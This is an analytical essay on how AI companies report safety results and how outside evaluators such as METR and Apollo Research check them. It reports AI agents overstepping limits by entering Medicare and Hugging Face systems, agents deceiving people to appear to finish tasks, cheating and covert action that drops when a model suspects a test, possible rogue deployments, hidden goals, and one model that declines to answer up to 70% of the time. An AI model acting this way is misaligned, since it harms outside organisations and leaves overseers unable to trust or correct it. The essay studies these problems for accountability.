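Independence alone does not produce the second case, because it removes only one reason for passing an unsafe model. An outsider with nothing to gain from the result may still lack time or skill. If such an outsider also passed 60% of unsafe models, the reader would be back at 86%. To reach 97%, the examiner must be good at finding danger and have no motive to overlook it. A highly skilled and honest internal team would do just as well, but readers would have no way of knowing that it had those qualities.

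By the same arithmetic, people should take a company's bad news seriously. With the first set of numbers, a bad report would cut the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 33%. The real drop should be larger, because companies probably give their own safe models a bad report less than 5% of the time.

A company can publish only accurate results and still give a misleading picture of a model's safety. Suppose it runs five tests, each of which catches an unsafe model 83% of the time, and publishes only the best result. If the tests err independently, an unsafe model has about a 61% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of passing at least one, which makes the report nearly worthless. Few companies would do anything so crude, but the people who choose which tests to run, when to stop and what to write up can unintentionally produce a milder version of the same effect.

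The Forum advises outside reviewers to check a developer's case for safety for reasoning errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none, or using the supportive data and dismissing the rest. The Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, also acknowledges that attempts to repeat a company's tests often reveal mistakes in how the company ran them.

### What companies choose to report

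The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Wan and colleagues, provides the most systematic evidence on what companies publish. Its third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in October 2026.

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

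The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI scored 35. The indicators that concern evaluation are the most relevant here:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The outsiders it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
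| Results of risk tests done before release, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company published results on what its model could do, but fewer than a third published risk test results by launch. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since capability results help sell the model and risk results could help someone sue the company. The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

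The Index measures how much companies disclose, so a company's score doesn't show whether its models are dangerous. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mostly sell to other businesses and don't build the most powerful models, so they may have less embarrassing information to disclose. An indicator on risk testing gives a company credit for publishing results, whatever the quality of the tests.

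The fall in the Index's average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41, dominated news reports but is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it looks. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The mix of companies also changed, and only half as many wrote their own reports as in 2024. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, partly because they include new information in them. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) cautioned readers about the comparison.

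Specific omissions are better evidence of a decline, because changes to the indicators can't explain them. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta, whose score fell by about half, published no technical report for Llama 4.

Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 sources that appeared later, most of them by third parties. They scored each document on seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and moderators. For each subject, a document got 0 if it did not cover it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail for a reader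 to understand what the results meant.

The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, with a gap on all seven subjects. Only about 8% of the developers' reports included anything on the labour of data workers and moderators, and outsiders could rarely cover this themselves because they don't have the information.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found third-party work by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias entered the comparison because it was about bias. A developer's report on a new model was scored on all seven subjects and got a zero for each one it left out. The scores also measure only how much detail a report has, not the quality of the evaluation. The study left out safety tests by groups such as METR, so it doesn't show whether outsiders disclose more than companies about subjects such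 as cyberattacks. It does show that people who relied only on developers' reports would have learned very little about most of the seven subjects.

Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with developers are in some ways more revealing than the scores. One person at a for-profit company said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are compulsory. Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because it had become "a touchy subject" and they didn't want to look bad. Developers reported this impact more often before late 2023, so they evidently know how. Lack of methods or staff is a more plausible excuse on other subjects, and several interviewees complained that good tests for privacy or labour conditions do not exist.

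According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness and privacy.

### Scores that readers cannot compare

Even if a company publishes its results each time it releases a model, readers can tell whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one only if the company tested both in the same way.

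Small changes in a test can greatly affect its results. The Forum notes that models may be surprisingly sensitive to slight differences in wording, and that results can also depend on the scoring method and on settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The number of attempts also affects the score. In an invented example, a company reports that its old model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and its new model solved 35%, but the old model had ten attempts at each task and the new one had only one. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the old model succeeded on about 5% of its attempts. The new model would then be about seven times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, despite its lower score.

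Companies can have good reasons for changing their tests. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer show differences between them, and better tools for agents may reveal abilities that the old set-up missed. But changing the set-up is a problem if the company doesn't also run the old model again, or doesn't publish enough detail for others to run it. Only two of the 13 companies in the Index released the code and prompts for their capability tests. Six published no policy on how they number and retire versions of their models, so outsiders may not know whether the old model will still be available for comparison.

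The Transparency Index has the same problem, since its scores for 2024 and 2025 come from largely different questions. But Wan and colleagues published both sets of indicators and a count of what had changed, so readers can give the headline result less weight. Free Systems tries to do something similar for companies' reports with *Model Cards*, a project that turns them into trading cards that show how tests change from one model to the next. The cards can't include settings that the companies never published.

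Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor was presumably based on a sound comparison, because OpenAI had both models and could give them the same tests. Readers who have only the published reports can seldom make such a comparison.

### Late reports

When only the company knows about a problem, it decides when everyone else finds out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

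The two delays had different causes. During the first, OpenAI did not know for at least a month what its own agent had done. The company later caught its disobedient agent within 15 minutes in September, so its monitoring could work quickly, but it evidently did not catch everything. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but more candour would not have. An outside evaluator could have helped only with access to the agent's records and time to read them.

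The second delay lasted between ten days and about six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Some of that delay may have been reasonable. A company has to establish what happened before telling a foreign government that an AI agent has been in its health system, and a false alarm would also do harm. But in the meantime, the people responsible for the files could not check what the agent had seen or close the gap it had used. OpenAI alone judged how long a delay was reasonable, despite its obvious interest in the matter.

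An outside evaluator would not necessarily have shortened the second delay. If the evaluator had found the records in August but promised to keep OpenAI's secrets, Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI. Removing this kind of delay requires that someone who knows about the incident be free, or obliged, to report it.

### When silence is informative

If one developer publishes its results on biological weapons and its rival publishes none, readers might infer that the rival has something to hide. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when this kind of inference is sound.

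Suppose sellers' products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and can either prove it or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers will assume that each product is average, at 50. Every seller whose product is above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, buyers know that a silent seller's product is between 0 and 50, and assume 25. That gives every seller above 25 a reason to disclose. The process continues until only the worst seller gains nothing by disclosing. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has the worst product, even though no law requires disclosure.

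The result depends heavily on the assumption that sellers can't lie. If buyers can't check, a seller at 20 can claim to be at 90. Buyers learn to ignore such claims, so an honest seller at 90 gains nothing by speaking, and buyers can infer little about quality from silence. AI is closer to this situation. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat.

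Some of the other assumptions fail too. Buyers have to know that the seller has the information, but people outside an AI company often don't know whether it ran a particular test. An interviewee from a non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that there weren't enough researchers to evaluate social impacts, so a gap in a report may mean that the developer lacks the information rather than that it is hiding a bad result.

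Disclosure also has to do the company little or no harm. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Companies can use such concerns as excuses, but as long as some of the concerns are real, a company may withhold good results, and readers can't distinguish it from a company withholding bad ones.

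Buyers also have to pay attention. In a suggestive result from the Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because business customers ask more questions, since they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Someone using a chatbot for homework is unlikely to notice that its developer published no risk results, let alone draw the economists' conclusion.

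Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, while IBM scored 95. If staying silent did companies much harm, IBM's score should have put pressure on the others to follow. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

Outside evaluators could make some claims checkable. Once a competent outsider has confirmed one company's results, a rival that refuses the same test looks worse, even though nobody has tested its model. But readers can draw that conclusion only if they know the rival refused.

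## What outside evaluators have found, and the access they needed

The argument's third premise is that outsiders can obtain the information that developers leave out of their own reports. So far they have obtained some of it. They have usually agreed with a company's main conclusion but found faults in the evidence and reasoning behind it. How much they could establish depended on what the company let them see.

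### Three levels of access

The simplest way to evaluate a model is to send it prompts and read its answers. Evaluators call this black-box access because they see only the inputs and outputs. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short note by Apollo Research, one of the groups that worked on that paper, argues that evaluators should establish why a model behaves as it does, which requires looking inside it.

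One problem with querying is that it can miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, perhaps because somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Well-chosen prompts improve the odds, but then the result depends on how good the evaluator is at choosing them.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't spell out what each of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues including Casper, proposes a level of access for each.

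| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "best practice" | Querying it, reading its raw reasoning, and using earlier checkpoints and versions without safeguards | An outline of the training data, a description of the safeguards, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| 2, "the state of the art" | Also fine-tuning it and seeing how probable it finds each possible next word | Also the methods behind the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
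| 3, "more innovative" | Also everything inside it | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and the rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 already gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary customer has. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for somebody who got past them, and the raw reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing. An evaluator with this access can tell the public that a model did something dangerous, but, as in red-teaming, a negative result supports a much weaker claim. If 1,000 random tests turn up no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for requests like those in the test. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that handles ten million such requests would fail 30,000 times.

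Level 2 makes it easier to support a claim that a model can't do something. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. Seeing the probabilities also reduces the number of queries needed. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 2,500 queries to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single query.

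At level 3, evaluators can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for signs that it has recognised a test or is deliberately underperforming. They can also compare the company's public claims with its internal reports, so they could tell the public whether the two match, which they can't establish by querying the model. They still couldn't certify that the model is safe, because interpreting activations is uncertain.

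Real evaluations often fall short of even the first level. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had tried level 3 methods on a closed model (one that people can't download). They think leading companies could offer level 2 now, since several have already provided parts of it. Their levels have no official standing, though, and they acknowledge that people can interpret the code differently.

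The scale is also meant for tests of what a model can do, so it hardly covers interviews with staff or records of how a company uses its own AI. METR has relied on such information for some of its most useful findings.

### Errors that outsiders caught

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR's questions led Anthropic to correct part of its argument.

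Anthropic's case relied partly on people being able to read the models' reasoning for signs of bad intent. This works only if training hasn't taught a model to leave such signs out. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or cheating. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

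METR asked a good question and Anthropic's staff investigated it, so METR didn't need to see inside the model. METR said afterwards that the exchange had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its staff about how it trained its models. Insiders may collectively know a system best, but the people who write the report can still be wrong about an important detail.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier draft's problems in the meantime.

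The same thing happened with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026, Anthropic revised it, and METR then reviewed the revision of 3 March. METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dropped two significant problems and six minor ones that the first had listed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its February review, which covers the report before Anthropic revised it. That is good advice for anyone judging how reliable Anthropic's unreviewed reports are, because the revised report looks better than the company's unaided work.

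One of METR's objections still applied to the March version. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of a junior researcher, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to Anthropic's system card, three of the 16 had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR considered the report's wording somewhat overstated and thought the follow-up might have pressured the five employees. Anyone who read both documents closely could have made this criticism, because the system card is public.

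### Agreement, and what it is worth

METR agreed with the main conclusion of both Anthropic reports. For Opus 4.6, it accepted that the risk of the model's own misconduct contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR is a competent outsider that had seen unpublished material, so its agreement should count for more than Anthropic's word alone.

But METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

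OpenAI and Anthropic mostly confirmed each other's results when they exchanged tests in the summer of 2025. Each company queried the other's public models through the developer API, with some filters turned off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, so in this respect they had less than level 1 access.

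Anthropic mainly used an AI agent, a version of Claude, that played the user in invented situations. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones, all scored by another copy of Claude. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic had expected to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Claude Opus 4 also helped with some of these requests but resisted more.

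OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful.

OpenAI wrote that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. Outsiders can't check this. If it is true, Anthropic told OpenAI little that it didn't know, but the public could now read a rival's account of how GPT-4.1 behaved with its filters off. By the time the two companies published their results on 27 August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and people had been using the tested models for months.

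Both companies warned readers against treating the scores as a ranking. OpenAI, for instance, had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models and then tried them on Claude. An attack that works on one model may miss another's weak spots, so Claude's good score on that test may overstate its resistance to attack.

### What reviewers had to take on trust

METR gave a verdict of "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's central claims about Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's assessment. One reason was that METR knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had not caught. An assessment that misses small faults may also miss larger ones. While measuring what the model could do, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although differences in the set-up make the comparison rough.

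Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment measuring how well the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws. The model was probably less skilled at this than the company had reported. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about the report's other experiments.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models, based on an estimate of "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. METR saw the estimate but could not directly verify it. METR also wanted to check whether Anthropic's staff would give the same answers as the company. Anthropic let it interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but METR had managed to speak to only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the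 company's.

When METR published the review, it said that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process. This limits what the public can learn from METR's agreement. The review was good at catching honest mistakes, and Anthropic evidently made some. It would have been much less useful against a company that hid its data, as tobacco firms did for decades, because METR relied on the company to answer truthfully. Supporters of independent evaluation often have that kind of company in mind.

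### Agents inside the companies

METR set the questions for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* itself instead of reviewing a company's case. It asked whether the agents in use inside the four companies between mid-February and mid-March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", its term for agents running without permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives results from standard tests and eight open-ended challenges that METR ran on the models. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but they were considerably weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete it or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain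 long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and METR found weaknesses in it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

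Some of this evidence could only come from the companies. For example, they gave METR information about their models' architecture that established that the most capable ones can't reason at length without writing the reasoning down, which nobody could have established by querying the models. This limitation makes monitoring a model's reasoning likely to work.

This time METR made its own estimate of a risk inside four companies at once, rather than checking a company's report. The public had no such estimate from an outsider before. It is the best evidence so far that outsiders can obtain important information that company reports don't supply.

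But METR had to make concessions to get this access. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn before approving what METR could disclose, and the public would not have heard about it. The companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers therefore learned about agents at leading companies in general, but little about which company had the most to fix. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

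### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, even if the evaluator has plenty of access. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper by Apollo Research and AVERI, describes an experiment that measured how much difference this evaluation awareness makes.

Apollo, working with OpenAI, found that o3 acted covertly less often when its written reasoning included speculation that it was being tested. Removing those passages raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 behaves in ordinary use as it did with the passages removed, an unedited test would have understated its covert behaviour by almost half. Apollo could find this out only because OpenAI let it edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary querying doesn't allow.

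Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten signs of recognition 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning only 0.8% of the time. Anthropic used tools and access that outsiders generally lack. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get whatever access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

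One of METR's main objections to the Opus 4.6 report also concerned evaluation awareness. Anthropic had tried to tempt the model into misbehaving in artificial scenarios. METR expected that the model could recognise these as artificial, and thought readers could learn little from the results unless Anthropic investigated how often the model did so and whether this changed its behaviour.

A test can mislead even when the model believes it is real. Researchers at Anthropic note that an alarming transcript should change people's view of the risk only if something similar could plausibly happen in real use, and that one model may look worse than another merely because testers happened to find a set-up that makes it misbehave. In the exchange with OpenAI, the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary list of 250 opening prompts, and Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute scores are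 not meaningful by themselves. Testing in difficult situations tends to make a model seem worse than it is in daily use, while evaluation awareness makes it seem better, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What the finished model may not show

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the most important evidence may already be gone by the time outsiders get a nearly finished model.

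Suppose a model acquires a hidden goal partway through training. At first, its reasoning may reveal the goal. Further training may then teach the model to keep the goal out of its reasoning without removing it. Evaluators would then find nothing wrong with the finished model, although an earlier checkpoint would have revealed the goal.

A developer can cause this unintentionally by adding examples of nicer reasoning to the training data whenever its staff notice alarming reasoning. Each repair may be sensible on its own, but Apollo argues that after enough rounds the process is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide what it is thinking.

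Apollo wants outsiders to test earlier checkpoints, inspect the data and tasks used in training, and read a log of the problems the developer noticed during training and how it responded. The log would expose fewer trade secrets than the data, but nobody yet knows how many fixes to a model during training are too many. A log might have been useful in 2025, when Anthropic misjudged how much pressure its training had put on Opus 4's reasoning until METR asked about it.

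The case for these assessments is still speculative. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether hidden goals are easier to find during training, and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model of this kind outside experiments. It also hopes to do the assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading people that they are necessary. One advantage is that outsiders could inspect a training run while it is still going on, so they would not have to delay the release. Apollo considers such delays the biggest practical objection to testing the finished model.

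A model's situation also changes after release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools or lets it handle longer texts, and when other people find ways to improve its performance. METR now thinks that regularly reviewing a whole company is a much more promising way to assess the risk from misbehaving models than reviewing each model at its release.

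### Too few evaluators

All this would take far more people than the field has. METR produced the *Frontier Risk Report* and both reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, so a blind spot at one small organisation could affect all three.

Small teams also have to work fast. METR received the first draft of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report on 11 February and returned a draft review two weeks later. It received the revised report on 3 March and sent Anthropic its updated review the next day. One day is enough to check whether a company has answered earlier objections, but hardly enough to reassess its whole argument.

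More access would not help evaluators much without more staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed information is worth less to evaluators who have no time to read it. A company could give outside evaluators thousands of pages of training records, truthfully announce that this access was unprecedented, and still learn nothing from the evaluators because none of them had finished reading.

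### Tests that cause harm

Evaluation can also harm people who have no part in it. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models had got into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which the companies had run with an outside firm. OpenAI's agents were also being tested when they broke into Hugging Face.

The conditions that make a test informative also make such an accident more dangerous. To find the limits of what AI can do, evaluators want a capable model with its safeguards off, good tools and plenty of time. If they set up the test incorrectly, that model may attack someone who has nothing to do with the test. Outside evaluators can make this mistake as easily as developers can, and each additional evaluator adds another chance of it.

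The precautions that Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do, mainly guard against leaks and misuse by the evaluators. To protect people who aren't involved in the test, someone has to check beforehand that the model can't reach real systems, and monitor the model while the test runs.

These accidents also bear on the argument's first premise. The organisations that the models entered never agreed to the risk, so they have a strong claim to know what happened. They have that claim against both the developer and an outside evaluator that helped run the test.

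## How independent the evaluators are

METR's agreement with Anthropic's risk reports is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claims only if Anthropic has little influence over METR. A company can influence an evaluator by owning it, paying it, choosing it, controlling its conclusions, hiring its staff, or deciding whether to invite it back. An evaluator can be free of some of these influences but not others. For example, METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its reviews, but it can't start one until Anthropic gives it access.

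Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add that an evaluator needs both freedom from pressure and the ability to run its tests, repeat them, and continue testing from one model to the next. An organisation free to publish whatever it likes can still depend on computing power or model access that somebody else can withdraw.

### The evaluators' own standard

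More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September 2026, six days after Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The Forum is an association of evaluators. Its founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The signatories included eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but many signatories run or work for evaluators and so have an interest in companies letting evaluators in.

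The signatories want embedded evaluators to be free of ownership or control by AI developers and to have no other significant business with them. They accept that evaluators may be paid, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find. They want each company to bring in several organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. They also need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if the company dislikes their conclusions. They should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, except to the private data of customers and other third parties.

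The letter mentions a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which members of the Forum published in 2025. Evaluators use it to check whether an evaluation met minimum conditions. According to Adan and colleagues, these include freedom to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in about themselves. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

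### Money and ownership

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous, and investors bought risky mortgage debt that carried the highest rating. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) see the same danger in AI as long as developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

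Anthropic is directly paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, because of the work's "importance and urgency", according to CNBC (2026). Faculty also belongs to Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out.

This arrangement fails the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. The partnership may threaten Accenture's independence more than the fee does, because Accenture presumably earns more when businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A damning report could therefore hurt its sales, whoever paid for the report. A large consulting firm can survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator can, and it has a reputation to protect with its other clients. But Enron's auditors also worked for a large firm with a reputation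 to lose, and they missed the fraud.

Anthropic has said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

METR relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reports. That is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, and no AI company that objects to METR's work can bankrupt it. Companies still give METR tokens. Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but they count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

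Donors can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces who funds the Forum's members. He describes billionaires investing in AI companies while also funding charities that pay for evaluators, and staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if a charity with ties to the oil industry were paying for the organisations that check on BP and Shell.

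Bak-Coleman is asking whether the public can regard these organisations as independent. He says his point isn't about individuals' intentions, and the pattern doesn't show that any donor has changed a finding. His test, borrowed from METR, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would, but they might disagree about the direction of the bias. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund work on the danger that AI could destroy humanity. A donor who fears that outcome may prefer an alarming report, while one with shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring one.

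Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over the answers. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks in the most advanced models and neglect everyday ones, such as those from employers using AI to screen job applicants. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and their money came mostly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases from the developers they were helping to evaluate.

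The Forum's standard, AEF-1, only partly addresses ownership of evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. An evaluator only has to disclose a competitor's stake. The public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a rival that controlled one of OpenAI's evaluators would have a motive to make OpenAI look bad.

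### Former and future employers

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman considers this far too narrow. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company before its planned stock-market listing, and METR still correctly answered "No". Somebody who had recently left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and METR's checklist for that report doesn't mention this recent employment. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too, and *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

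Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from the disclosures METR published with its assessment, so METR was more open than the checklist required. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would take that to include a job offer. But specific questions are useful because people forget conflicts or would rather not mention them. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, where these gaps are well known.

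He wrote his second post in response to people involved in the Forum, who had answered the first by pointing him to AEF-1. He expected other critics to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities, or that former employees have sold their shares. Those replies would address particular conflicts but not his argument about the overall pattern.

Excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company would rule out most people who know how a leading laboratory works, because they learned it by working in one, as Beth Barnes did before she founded METR. A future job is probably a more serious conflict than a past one, because somebody who hopes to join a company has a clear reason to please it, while a former employee may feel grateful or resentful. Evaluators could copy the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let panel members with a relevant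 tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job, for example, could explain how the company works but leave the verdict to colleagues.

### Being chosen and invited back

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators themselves and will decide which ones to invite back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the pressure this creates. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who studies the AI industry, as arguing that researchers who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if nobody censors them.

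METR's record is mildly reassuring. Anthropic has invited it back despite its earlier criticisms, and in October and November 2026 METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's latest risk report. OpenAI also kept working with METR after the unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack in August. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

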